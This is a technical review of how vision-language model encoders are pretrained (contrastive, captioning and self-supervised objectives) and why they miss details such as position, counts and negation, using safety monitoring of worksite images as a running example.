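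Direct evidence also shows that a VLM need not inherit all of CLIP's confusions. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with a 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 that uses the same frozen encoder. CLIP correctly matched 20.7% of the MMVP-VLM pairs, and LLaVA-1.5 matched 49.6%. LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 patch vectors, while CLIP uses a single vector, so "CLIP-blind" describes that single vector better than the encoder. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, trained linear probes on the outputs of CLIP and other encoders and could recover even rotation, a typical CLIP weakness, to within about three degrees.

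### The effect of choosing pairs by CLIP's errors

The benchmark's image pairs were selected using similarity scores from OpenAI's ViT-L-14, so that model's low MMVP-VLM average is partly a result of the selection. Some of the lead of SigLIP and DFN may exist only because their scores weren't used to select pairs. The selection also means that MMVP results can't be used to estimate how often a VLM errs on ordinary photographs. A model could fail most of these pairs and still make few mistakes on images of a construction site, if such pairs are rare there.

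Using DINOv2 as the reference restricts the search further. A pair qualifies only if DINOv2 separates the two pictures, so the benchmark leaves out any difference that both encoders miss. The search also excluded pairs that CLIP separates and DINOv2 confuses, though these might be common too.

A model can still answer wrongly when its encoder separates the two images. An early LLaVA model scored 5.5% on MMVP with CLIP's features and 13.4% when Tong and colleagues replaced them with DINOv2's, even though the benchmark contains only pairs that DINOv2 separates. For some pairs, the difference in DINOv2's features may have reflected a different detail from the one in the question. For others, the rest of the model presumably failed to use the information in the features.

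Some of the same weaknesses appear in tests that don't depend on CLIP's errors. In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 21 VLMs on images in which they had moved, resized and rotated objects and arrows. On rotated arrows with eight possible directions, GPT-4o was right 77% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 42%. The researchers attribute the errors mainly to poor alignment between the encoder's output and the language model. If they are right, the encoder's pretraining is a smaller part of the problem.

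### MMVP scores in 2025 and 2026

Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, give newer MMVP results by question and by pair.

| Model | Questions right (%) | Pairs right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.7 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 52.3 | 20.7 |

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, got twice as many pairs right as GPT-4V, and a small open model also scored higher than GPT-4V. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored oddly low for a newer model, perhaps partly because of how the researchers prompted it or extracted its answers.

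Other papers give only one number per model. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, report scores between 51.5% and 69.4% for several further-trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *V-Reflection* (2026) reports 72.3% for its own model and 58.3% for GPT-4o. The *V-Reflection* figures, at least, probably count single questions, because the paper's score for the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B works out to 65.3%, much closer to Park and colleagues' question score than to their pair score. The 72.3% and GPT-4V's original 38.7% may therefore be different measures.

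### Humanity's First Exam

The best evidence on the newest models comes from a broader test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with images. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. At least three of four people had to solve the original. Each model had six tries at every question.

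Kelly and colleagues' main measure rewards consistency. If a model answers question j of a family correctly in cⱼ of its six tries, the family's score is

score = Πⱼ [ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4) ]

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n and the product runs over the four questions. This is the probability that four randomly chosen tries at each question, 16 in all, are correct. A single wrong answer in a family's 24 tries reduces the score from 1 to one third.

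The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on consistency. The table shows four of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning effort tested.

| Model | Single try (%) | Consistency, all questions (%) | Consistency, mathematics and algorithms (%) | Consistency, vision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
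| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 75.2 | 51.5 |

Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. A language model assigned the causes, and a second model attributed almost the same share to perception. The two largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%), both of which also appear among the nine patterns from 2024. Kelly and colleagues did not compare vision encoders, so they can't tell whether contrastive pretraining is responsible. They also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, and generated most of the images with Gemini, so the error rates don't apply directly to a camera on a building site.

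Extra reasoning does little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and algorithms, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Repeated attempts may not help either. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of all questions correctly on one try and 97.9% on at least one of four, so nearly all its remaining errors recur. Different models can also fail on the same picture. Fifteen of the 18 models failed one variant of a spatial question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The models gave only 11 wrong answers in total to the other three questions in that family.

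Kelly and colleagues conclude that the top models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they solve nearly every family at least once in 16 tries. But those tries cover four different questions, and a correct answer about one picture doesn't help an overseer that has to judge another.

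## What captioning pretraining changes, and how much the objective matters

A contrastive loss does little to train an encoder to record a detail unless another caption in the batch differs in that detail. One possible remedy is a captioning objective, in which a decoder predicts the words of the image's caption from the encoder's output. If the contrastive loss caused most of an overseer's blind spots, encoders trained with captioning should have far fewer of them. These encoders are better at some tasks, especially reading text in images, but the most tightly controlled comparison so far found only small differences overall.

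### The Cap and CapPa losses

Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, trained encoders with two versions of this objective. The simpler one, Cap, joins a vision encoder to a text decoder half as deep. The decoder has access to all the patch vectors f(x) of an image x and predicts each token of the caption from the image and the earlier tokens. For a caption with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

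L(Cap) = −(1/n) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | f(x), y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

averaged over all image-caption pairs. The error signal passes through the decoder into the encoder. A developer who wants the encoder for a VLM then discards the decoder.

CapPa changes what the decoder sees. For a random 75% of training examples, placeholders replace the whole caption, and the decoder predicts every position at once from the image alone:

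L(parallel) = −(1/n) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | f(x))

L(CapPa) = 0.25 · L(Cap) + 0.75 · L(parallel)

The decoder must still put each word in its correct position, so listing the right words in any order isn't enough.

In the caption "a worker on a scaffold without a helmet", a decoder given the first seven words can predict the eighth with little help from the image. If it gives "helmet" a probability of 0.9 from the text alone, the image can reduce the loss on that word by at most 0.11 nats. When the earlier words are hidden, the decoder has only the word's position to go on. If one caption in 10,000 has "helmet" in that position, the loss without the image is 9.2 nats, and nearly all of any reduction has to come from the encoder. However, much of that reduction comes from recognising a building site rather than from detecting whether the worker is wearing a helmet.

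Tschannen and colleagues varied the share of training that used parallel prediction, and 75% gave the most balanced improvement across their classification tests. Hiding only some of the earlier words did not improve the encoder. They also replaced the untrained decoder with a frozen, pretrained language model, T5. The encoder's accuracy on ImageNet, with ten labelled examples per class, fell from 48.7% to 42.8%, and it recovered as they let more of T5's weights change. A decoder that already predicts words well may rely less on the encoder's output, so training improves the encoder less.

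### What a detail is worth to the loss

Suppose the encoder recognises scaffolds but records nothing about headgear, and "with a helmet" and "without a helmet" are equally common in captions of such scenes. At the sixth word, the decoder's best prediction gives "with" and "without" a probability of one half each, for a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats. This loss doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Under the contrastive loss, the same encoder had almost nothing left to learn when the other captions described unrelated scenes. With captioning, each attribute that a caption mentions produces its own gradient, so training doesn't need a nearly identical caption for comparison.

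Details that captions omit produce no such gradient. If encoding a detail lowers the loss by 0.69 nats on captions that mention it, but only 0.1% of captions do, the average loss per caption falls by about 0.0007 nats. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.8 nats per token on new captions for a one-billion-parameter model trained on alt-texts. At that rate, the loss on a ten-token caption would be about 28 nats, some 40,000 times the average reduction from encoding the rare detail.

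An encoder can still learn a detail that reduces the average captioning loss only slightly. Tschannen and colleagues trained on nine billion examples, counting repeats, so if 0.1% of captions mentioned a detail, nine million examples would train the encoder to record it. Whether the encoder does so presumably depends on what else competes for its capacity. If no caption mentions the detail, recording it doesn't directly reduce the loss, and the encoder will keep the information only if it helps predict something else.

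### Captioning and contrastive training on the same data

OpenAI had rejected captioning because its early captioning model learned slowly. Tschannen and colleagues found that this disadvantage was largest with a ResNet-50, the type of encoder OpenAI had used when it tested captioning, and smaller with the vision transformers that are now standard.

"Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too" compares CapPa, a captioning model, with a CLIP-type contrastive model trained on the same billion image-text pairs with about the same amount of compute. The encoders were then frozen, and a new decoder was trained on each. With the larger encoders, ImageNet accuracy was almost equal, at 84.4% for CapPa and 84.7% for the contrastive model. CapPa scored higher on questions about images, with 70.9% against 68.5% on VQAv2, a general test, and 65.6% against 61.3% on OCR-VQA, which requires reading.

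The gains looked much larger on ARO, the test of rearranged captions on which CLIP had behaved like a bag of words. Cap scored 88.9% on attributes, while the retrained contrastive model scored 53.2%. But a decoder trained on captions without images reached 83.7%, and on word order it came within half a point of Cap. Most of the improvement on ARO therefore came from learning which sentences are plausible.

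SugarCrepe's wrong captions are designed to sound as natural as the right ones, so the test is harder to pass by judging the text alone. On captions made wrong by swapping words, Cap scored 84.0% and the contrastive model 63.2%. Tschannen and colleagues take this as strong evidence that captioning gives a model abilities that contrastive training does not. However, Cap scored the captions with its pretrained decoder, while the contrastive model compared one vector for the image with one for the caption. The gap could therefore come from how the two models score captions rather than from what their vision encoders record.

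### Two encoders trained only on captions

*OpenVision 2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed the contrastive loss from the original OpenVision recipe and kept only the captioning loss, which trains the model to predict each word of a caption with the earlier words visible. Removing the contrastive loss cut pretraining of one mid-sized encoder from 83 hours to 57. In a VLM with 336-pixel images, the score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, rose from 68.3% to 68.9%, but the score on ChartQA, a test of answering questions about charts, fell from 68.0% to 62.3%.

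OpenVision 2 removes the contrastive loss, but it also uses a newer set of machine-written captions and hides about two thirds of the patch vectors from the decoder. In a separate experiment, hiding that many vectors raised the TextVQA score from 53.8% to 56.9%. The other changes may therefore have offset a drop in performance from removing the contrastive loss.

The text of the captions made a larger difference on most tests. When Liu and colleagues kept the loss function the same but replaced the original alt-texts with captions written by a VLM, the TextVQA score rose from 51.8% to 56.9%, and the score on GQA, a test about objects and their relations, rose from 55.4% to 61.9%.

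*Let ViT Speak* (Fang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also removed the separate decoder. Its model, GenLIP, is a single transformer that receives the image patches followed by the caption and learns only to predict the next caption token. The patches attend to each other but not to the text, so the same network can later encode images without captions.

Fang and colleagues trained three types of encoder on the same two billion samples, then froze each one and attached it to the same language model. SigLIP averaged 54.4 over 14 benchmarks, OpenVision 2 averaged 55.9 and GenLIP averaged 57.2. GenLIP's lead was largest on documents and charts. On ChartQA it scored 35.0%, compared with 26.1% for SigLIP and 27.8% for OpenVision 2. But OpenVision 2 was clearly better than GenLIP on OCRBench, another reading test, perhaps because, unlike GenLIP, it had an extra stage of training on larger images.

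The finished GenLIP encoders show no consistent advantage over SigLIP 2 on MMVP, the benchmark built from image pairs that CLIP confuses. GenLIP scored 38.0%, 37.3% and 40.0% at three encoder sizes, compared with 37.3%, 39.3% and 36.7% for SigLIP 2. If these scores are percentages of the benchmark's 150 pairs, the gaps are one, three and five pairs. The encoders' training data also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective.

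Captioning can also produce its own shortcut. In an early version of GenLIP, a summary of the whole image collected in a few positions, mainly the first in the sequence, and the model used those positions to predict the caption. The summary was enough for captioning, but the other patch vectors lost some local detail. Fang and colleagues added a learned gate to each layer that can weaken the attention output at each position. With the gate, ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% to 83.1%. A helmet monitor depends on the patch vectors around a person's head, so this kind of shortcut could harm it even if the model writes good captions.

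### Whole images and regions in chest X-rays

An encoder can learn from a caption for the whole image or from phrases attached to parts of it. Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026), in *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?*, compared these options on chest X-rays. They trained the same type of encoder from scratch on 100,000 imaging studies with each of nine objectives or combinations of objectives, then froze each encoder and trained a new component for each task. The whole-image objectives used the radiologist's full report, while the regional ones used phrases linked to boxes around anatomical structures, such as the left lung.

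The table shows the five single objectives. Detection requires the model to draw a box around each abnormality and is scored by mean average precision, which penalizes both misses and false alarms. BLEU-4 measures how many four-word sequences in the model's answer to a question match the reference answer.

| Training objective | Detection | Questions about one X-ray (BLEU-4) | Questions about changes between two X-rays (BLEU-4) |
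|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning, whole image | 3.8 | 24.0 | 46.8 |
| Contrastive, whole image | 2.7 | 20.9 | 44.6 |
| Contrastive with SigLIP's loss, whole image | 5.0 | 21.6 | 44.9 |
| Captioning, regions | 5.6 | 26.4 | 43.7 |
| Contrastive, regions | 6.6 | 28.6 | 46.5 |

With whole images, captioning beat the standard contrastive loss in all three columns, but with regions, the contrastive loss did better. SigLIP's loss, however, beat captioning at detection even with whole images. On classification, where the model only names the diseases present, whole-image contrastive training did best of the five, though the scores were close.

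BLEU-4 scores depend on wording as well as accuracy. Whole-image contrastive training scored 20.9 and whole-image captioning 19.4 on a measure of whether answers about a single X-ray contained the right clinical facts. The detection scores are low for every objective. Musinguzi and colleagues warn that the ranking might change if the encoder kept learning during later training.

The gain from regions is the most relevant result for an overseer that must find a small hazard in a large scene. Achieving it requires someone to mark and describe the regions, which is expensive. In an image of a building site, an annotator would have to draw a box around a worker's bare head and write that the worker has no helmet.

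### Five encoders on one compute budget

Brown and colleagues at Meta and New York University ran the broadest controlled test of whether the pretraining objective matters in a finished VLM. They trained everything from scratch, including the language model, because published VLMs differ in too many ways at once. Every encoder had the same 0.4-billion-parameter architecture, and all the images came from the same web collection.

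They pretrained four encoders, each with a different objective. MetaCLIP uses CLIP's contrastive loss, and Cap and CapPa use the losses given above. WebSSL learns from images alone, by giving matching outputs for different crops of a picture and predicting the features of hidden patches, much as DINOv2 does. They trained a fifth encoder jointly with the language model from the start, with no pretraining.

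For a fair comparison, Brown and colleagues gave every recipe the same total number of arithmetic operations. With a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, the total was 1.04 × 10²², and pretraining the encoder took up 15% of it. The recipe without pretraining used that 15% for more joint training of the encoder and language model. In the joint stage, 70% of the training sequences were plain text and 30% were images with captions. Brown and colleagues then gave each model the same further training on questions and answers and evaluated it on 16 visual question-answering tests in four categories. The table gives the overall average and two of the categories, in percent.

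| Encoder | Average, 1.7B | Text and charts, 1.7B | Vision-centric, 1.7B | Average, 4B | Vision-centric, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separate pretraining | 49.0 | 43.4 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 54.0 |
| MetaCLIP | 47.5 | 40.3 | 50.2 | 46.5 | 48.1 |
| MetaCLIP, frozen | 45.5 | 36.6 | 48.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Cap | 48.3 | 39.8 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 48.4 |
| CapPa | 47.2 | 40.1 | 50.1 | not tested | not tested |
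| WebSSL | 49.3 | 39.8 | 55.5 | 48.1 | 49.8 |

At 1.7B, the four pretrained encoders that kept learning average within 2.1 points of each other. Cap is slightly ahead of MetaCLIP and CapPa slightly behind, so hiding the earlier words brought no benefit here. The encoder without pretraining practically ties with WebSSL, the best of the four. WebSSL had the lowest ImageNet accuracy before joint training, at 61.5%, and MetaCLIP the highest, at 73.0%, so that accuracy was a poor guide to the results.

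The objectives differ more on vision-centric questions, such as those about counting, depth and the position of objects. WebSSL scores 5.3 points higher than MetaCLIP on these questions, which fits the idea that an encoder trained without captions keeps details that captions leave out. To see how much the wording of the questions helps a model answer them, Brown and colleagues also trained a text-only model and tested it with blank images. It scored 43.5% on the vision-centric questions. WebSSL's lead looks large relative to this baseline, since WebSSL scores 12.0 points above it and MetaCLIP 6.7, although the blank-image model had a smaller training budget.

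The lead may partly be noise. On CV-Bench-3D, one of the four vision-centric tests, the encoder without pretraining scored 49.4%, 44.4%, 51.2% and 58.8% at four successively larger budgets. A swing of 14.4 points on one test moves the category average by 3.6 points. At 4B, WebSSL's lead over MetaCLIP on these questions shrank to 1.7 points.

At 4B, the encoder without pretraining leads in every category, and its average is 3.1 points above WebSSL's. That lead is partly due to the total training budget, which was smaller than at 1.7B. Pretraining still used the same amount, about 27% of the total, which left less for joint training. The 1.7B results are therefore better evidence about the objectives.

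### When the pretrained encoder is free

Most developers download a pretrained encoder instead of pretraining one themselves. To test this case, Brown and colleagues gave every 1.7B model the same joint training and did not count the encoder's pretraining. Increasing MetaCLIP pretraining more than sixfold raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.4% to 84.4% but lowered the visual question-answering average from 43.2% to 41.6%. With no encoder pretraining, that average was 43.5%.

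Brown and colleagues also started from a language model that had already trained on about a trillion tokens of text, which is closer to how companies build VLMs. Here the free MetaCLIP encoder did worse than one trained from scratch, mostly on text, charts and vision-centric questions. They suspect that a finished language model already relies on text and has trouble reshaping contrastive features that lack fine detail. This is the most direct support in their study for blaming contrastive pretraining. But their encoders learned from the same images as the rest of the model, whereas the SigLIP 2 encoder saw 40 billion image-text samples in its pretraining, so the study can't rule out a benefit from that much additional data.

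Several other choices changed the average about as much as the objective did, or more. The rows below have different budgets, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Change | Average before (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from the best to the worst pretraining objective | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| Freezing the MetaCLIP encoder during joint training | 47.5 | 45.5 |
| Removing the encoder | 44.4 | 39.0 |
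| Withholding images for the first quarter of training | 42.5 | 35.0 |

Google froze Gemma 3's encoder, so the effect of freezing matters for the guard models built on it. Freezing MetaCLIP lowered scores by 3.7 points on text and charts but by only 1.4 on vision-centric questions. The last row compares models that saw the same number of image-text examples, so the loss came from the late start rather than from seeing fewer examples.

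None of the 16 tests concerns safety oversight, such as judging whether an image breaks a policy or a worker is in danger. Rare failures can also have little effect on an average. If questions about protective equipment made up 1% of a test and an encoder caused a model to fail all of them, the score would fall by at most one point. Brown and colleagues treat differences of that size as ties. Their results show that the objective explains little of the average, but a particular blind spot could still depend heavily on it.

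### Why the caption-matching gap disappeared

Brown and colleagues repeated the SugarCrepe test with their finished models, before training them on questions and answers. Each model had to give the correct caption a higher probability than the altered one. The 1.7B models scored as follows on replaced and swapped captions.

| Encoder | Correct image (%) | Unrelated image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No separate pretraining | 78.9 | 64.7 |
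| MetaCLIP | 78.8 | 64.7 |
| WebSSL | 79.9 | 65.1 |
| Cap | 78.4 | 64.3 |
| CapPa | 78.9 | 64.4 |
| No encoder | 79.5 | 66.8 |

Captioning no longer has the large advantage it had in Tschannen and colleagues' experiment, likely because every model here processes captions through a language model that predicts words. MetaCLIP's encoder does as well as the others when the comparison of two finished vectors is removed. This agrees with Koishigarina and colleagues' finding that CLIP's image vectors contain information about which object has which colour, but that its matching with text misses it.

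The models still score well above the 50% expected from guessing when the image is unrelated, so about half of each model's advantage over guessing comes from the text alone, even on a test meant to prevent this. This reliance on text also makes SugarCrepe a weak test of encoders. The model without an encoder scores as well as the rest, although it is much worse at answering questions about images.

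### What an encoder contributes apart from its pretraining

If pretraining adds so little, a developer might leave out the encoder and feed image patches straight into the language model, as Google did with the 12B version of Gemma 4. But Brown and colleagues found that the model without an encoder did worst on text and charts, scoring 25.2% compared with 38.2% for the model with an untrained encoder. Across five sizes of language model, it needed about three times as much computing power to reach the same visual question-answering average.

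Adding 0.4 billion parameters to the language model, the size of the encoder, left the average at about 39%, so the missing parameters don't explain the gap. The same number of parameters closed the gap when Brown and colleagues placed them in the language model's first eight layers and reserved them for image data. That version scored 45.0%, compared with 44.4% for the model with an encoder. Image data seems to need some early processing of its own, whether or not a separate encoder does it.

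Two results limit the finding. A small four-layer network that compressed 640-pixel images into the usual 256 vectors matched a full encoder working from 224-pixel images. An earlier study also found that models without encoders did as well as models with them. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to a low learning rate for the encoder. When they cut that rate to a hundredth of its value in a 1B model, the model's average score fell from 36.3% to 31.2%, almost the same as without an encoder. Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model without an encoder but gave its successor, Inkling 2 Small, a 292-million-parameter encoder.

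### Joint training still learns from captions

An encoder trained from scratch with a language model skips the contrastive stage, but its error signal still comes from text. In Brown and colleagues' joint training, the models were trained only to predict text tokens, not to reconstruct the image. The text for the images consisted of captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-32B, another VLM. If those captions tend to leave out a missing helmet, joint training puts no more pressure on the new encoder to record it than captioning puts on a Cap encoder. WebSSL's encoder was first trained without text, but it then went through the same joint training.

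The choice of captions matters at this stage. With a 1B language model and an encoder trained from scratch, replacing Qwen's captions with the original alt-texts lowered the average from 32.9% to 29.4%. After twice as much training, the gap was smaller, with 36.3% for Qwen's captions and 35.5% for alt-texts. Changing only the captions used to pretrain a CapPa encoder had less effect, with 33.9% for rewritten captions and 33.2% for alt-texts. Both of those models were then jointly trained on Qwen's captions, which may have reduced the difference.

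The later training on questions and answers can supply what captions omit, because the questions can be about details such as how many people are in a picture or which way an arrow points. Brown and colleagues used about seven million examples, including some on counting and chart reading. A firm could add questions about helmets in the same way, and if it left the encoder unfrozen, training on the answers would directly push the encoder to record headgear.

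## What people leave out of captions

Contrastive and captioning objectives both train an encoder on captions, so neither directly rewards it for recording details that captions never mention. *CLIP-Lite* (2021) describes an encoder trained on MS-COCO captions that struggled to read text and count objects, and attributes these weaknesses to what the annotators chose to mention.

People tend to leave out of captions whatever seems obvious or unimportant, a habit known as reporting bias. Because these omissions aren't random, a larger dataset won't necessarily supply the missing details. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that reporting bias removes four kinds of information from captions (position, number, absence and order in time) and that collecting more captions of the same kind won't restore them.

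### Conversational norms

Their argument starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which describe what listeners expect of a cooperative speaker. The speaker should say enough but no more, say only what the evidence supports, stay relevant and be clear.

A caption for a photograph of two pets could truthfully be "a cat left of a dog", but most people would write "a cat and a dog". The longer caption implies that the cat's position matters, and it leaves unclear whose left is meant. Writing "six cats" takes more effort than writing "a group of cats", and the exact number is rarely useful to the reader. "There are no parrots" would be a baffling caption for a picture of a cat and a dog. Few people captioning a photograph of a boy throwing a ball would add that the ball will later fall.

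People do mention an absence when it surprises them. van Miltenburg (2016), in *Pragmatic factors in image description*, found that caption writers often use negation when a picture doesn't match their expectations, despite instructions to describe only what they can see. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports similar examples in Dutch and German. For instance, speakers of both languages, and of English, described a man with two prosthetic legs as having no legs. Caption writers are therefore more likely to mention a missing helmet than a missing parrot, but only if they know the site's rules and think the breach is worth mentioning.

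### Counting the rare words

To measure the omissions, Kamath and colleagues searched four collections of image text for keywords. They used "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for position; "before" and "after" for time; two to ten, as words and numerals, for number; and "not" and "n't" for negation. Many matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so for each kind of language in each collection they checked 100 matches by hand and multiplied the keyword count by the share that described something visible in the image. In LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images with alt-texts, 8.8% of captions contained number keywords, but only about a fifth of these counted visible things, which gives the estimate of 1.7%.

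| Text collection | Position (%) | Number (%) | Negation (%) | Time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web alt-texts) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| MS-COCO (captions by paid annotators) | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo training data | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. Colours are also easier to learn from few examples than a word like "before", because black looks much the same on a shoe as on a horse, while a scene before a game looks nothing like one before an exam.

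These estimates are rough. The negation search left out "no" and "without", so it would have missed "a worker without a helmet", and the true figure is probably higher than 0.1%. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) had earlier found common spatial prepositions in 0.2% of LAION captions. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) used a language model to check each match and also found that spatial relations were rare, though some terms were far more common than others.

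Even one caption in a thousand would be about two million captions in LAION-2B, although each contributes little to the average loss, as the earlier calculation for a rare detail showed. Some of these captions are also misleading, because web captions follow no common rule about whether "left" means the viewer's left or that of the person in the picture.

### Four tests of the omitted skills

Kamath and colleagues then tested models on each kind of information, using multiple-choice captions adapted from existing benchmarks. The position test has 412 photographs, each showing two household objects, with one on, under, left of or right of the other. The counting test has 507 pictures, each showing two to ten of something. In the negation test, 800 cropped photographs each come with four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red". Three of the captions name an attribute the object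 has, so only the fourth is true. In the time test, models choose whether each of 200 images shows the moment before or after an event. Generative models chose from the same options, listed in a written prompt, except in the counting test, where they gave a number.

| Model | Position (%) | Counting (%) | Negation (%) | Time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
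| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.6 | 47.3 | 33.4 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 98.5 | 84.6 | 46.4 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

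Human experts scored 100% on all four. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION, scored close to chance on position and time. On negation it scored about 12%, half of chance, because it ignored the word "not" and so gave higher scores to the three wrong captions, whose attributes were visible in the image. It got the negated captions right in roughly the cases where it failed to recognise the attribute.

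A model can fail in this way only if its image encoder has recorded the attributes, so the fault lies in how the model handles the sentence. This fault would directly affect an overseer that uses CLIP similarity to compare a frame with "a worker without a helmet". The generative models don't use CLIP's text encoder, so their low negation scores must have another cause.

The generative models did better overall, and the best were nearly perfect on position. The counting scores may overstate every model's ability, because the images come from LAION and have captions that mention a number, so they show objects that someone thought worth counting. OpenCLIP was also trained on LAION.

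### Newer results on negation and counting

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of negation in CLIP-type models. It introduces NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples. In the multiple-choice part, a model picks the true caption from four that differ in what they affirm or deny. Most CLIP models scored near the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 39%. On one set of photographs, OpenAI's CLIP was right 82% of the time when the true caption was affirmative and 3% when it was negative. Larger encoders did no better. Neither did SigLIP or AIMV2, an encoder pretrained to predict image patches and text in sequence, so the weakness isn't specific to CLIP's loss.

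Generative models also handle negation poorly. For *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) negated 7,379 two-choice questions about images and found that 20 VLMs did much worse on them than on the originals. Scores first fell and then rose as models grew.

It is harder to notice an absence without being asked about a particular object. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, had models describe what was missing from pictures of hazardous scenes. GPT-5.4 mentioned 34.7% of the missing objects on the reference list, Gemini 3.5 Flash 37.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 45.4%. Between 75% and 92% of what they did mention was correct. Low recall doesn't prove that the models failed to detect the other absences, since they may have left some out as unimportant, as people do.

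Counting has improved unevenly. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested models under several conditions and counted only exact answers as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 96% on synthetic dot arrays but only 49% to 51% on photographs of 8 to 80 objects, where it was off by three or four on average. The smaller GPT-5 mini scored 62% to 72% on photographs of two to ten objects and no more than 16% on the larger groups.

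### What scale changes

To see whether more training would help, Kamath and colleagues plotted the error of 32 OpenCLIP models against the computing power used to train them. The models differed in size, in the amount of LAION data (80 million, 400 million or two billion pairs) and in the number of examples processed during training (3, 13 or 34 billion). On ImageNet the error drops steeply as training grows. The four tests gave different curves:

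- On position, the points fit no clean curve, and the error did not fall with more computing power.
- On counting, the error fell, but reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.
- On negation, the error fell very slightly and stayed at about 87%.
- On time, the error did not fall.

This is the expected result if the share of useful captions stays the same as the dataset grows. But the curves cover only one family of contrastive models trained on one source of text. They can't rule out a sudden improvement at larger scales, as the researchers acknowledge, and they don't apply to VLMs. LLaVA-1.5 gained 24 points on position when its language model grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters. Both sizes use the same CLIP encoder, so the encoder's output already contained much of the information that the smaller model didn't use.

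Captions from other languages did not supply the missing information either. An OpenCLIP model trained partly on translated captions scored lower than its English-only counterpart on position, counting and time, though four points higher on negation. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit the same things, but one model is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

### Asking for the missing details

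If habit explains the omissions, different instructions should change them. Kamath and colleagues tested this by paying annotators to caption the same 100 MS-COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from MS-COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo (the caption collection behind Molmo), and the fourth was new and asked for all four kinds of information. Every caption needed at least eight words. The table shows how many captions per hundred contained each kind.

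| Kind of information | MS-COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | New instructions, asking for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions ask for counts and positions, and the resulting data mostly covers those. The increases from 2 to 52 for negation and from 2 to 44 for time are far too large to be chance. The new instructions increased mentions of position less, perhaps because annotators had three other things to mention.

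Requiring longer captions reduced some omissions but not others. When annotators had to write at least 50 words under the MS-COCO instructions, 10 of 50 captions gave a position and 25 gave a number, about double the earlier rates, but none used negation or mentioned time.

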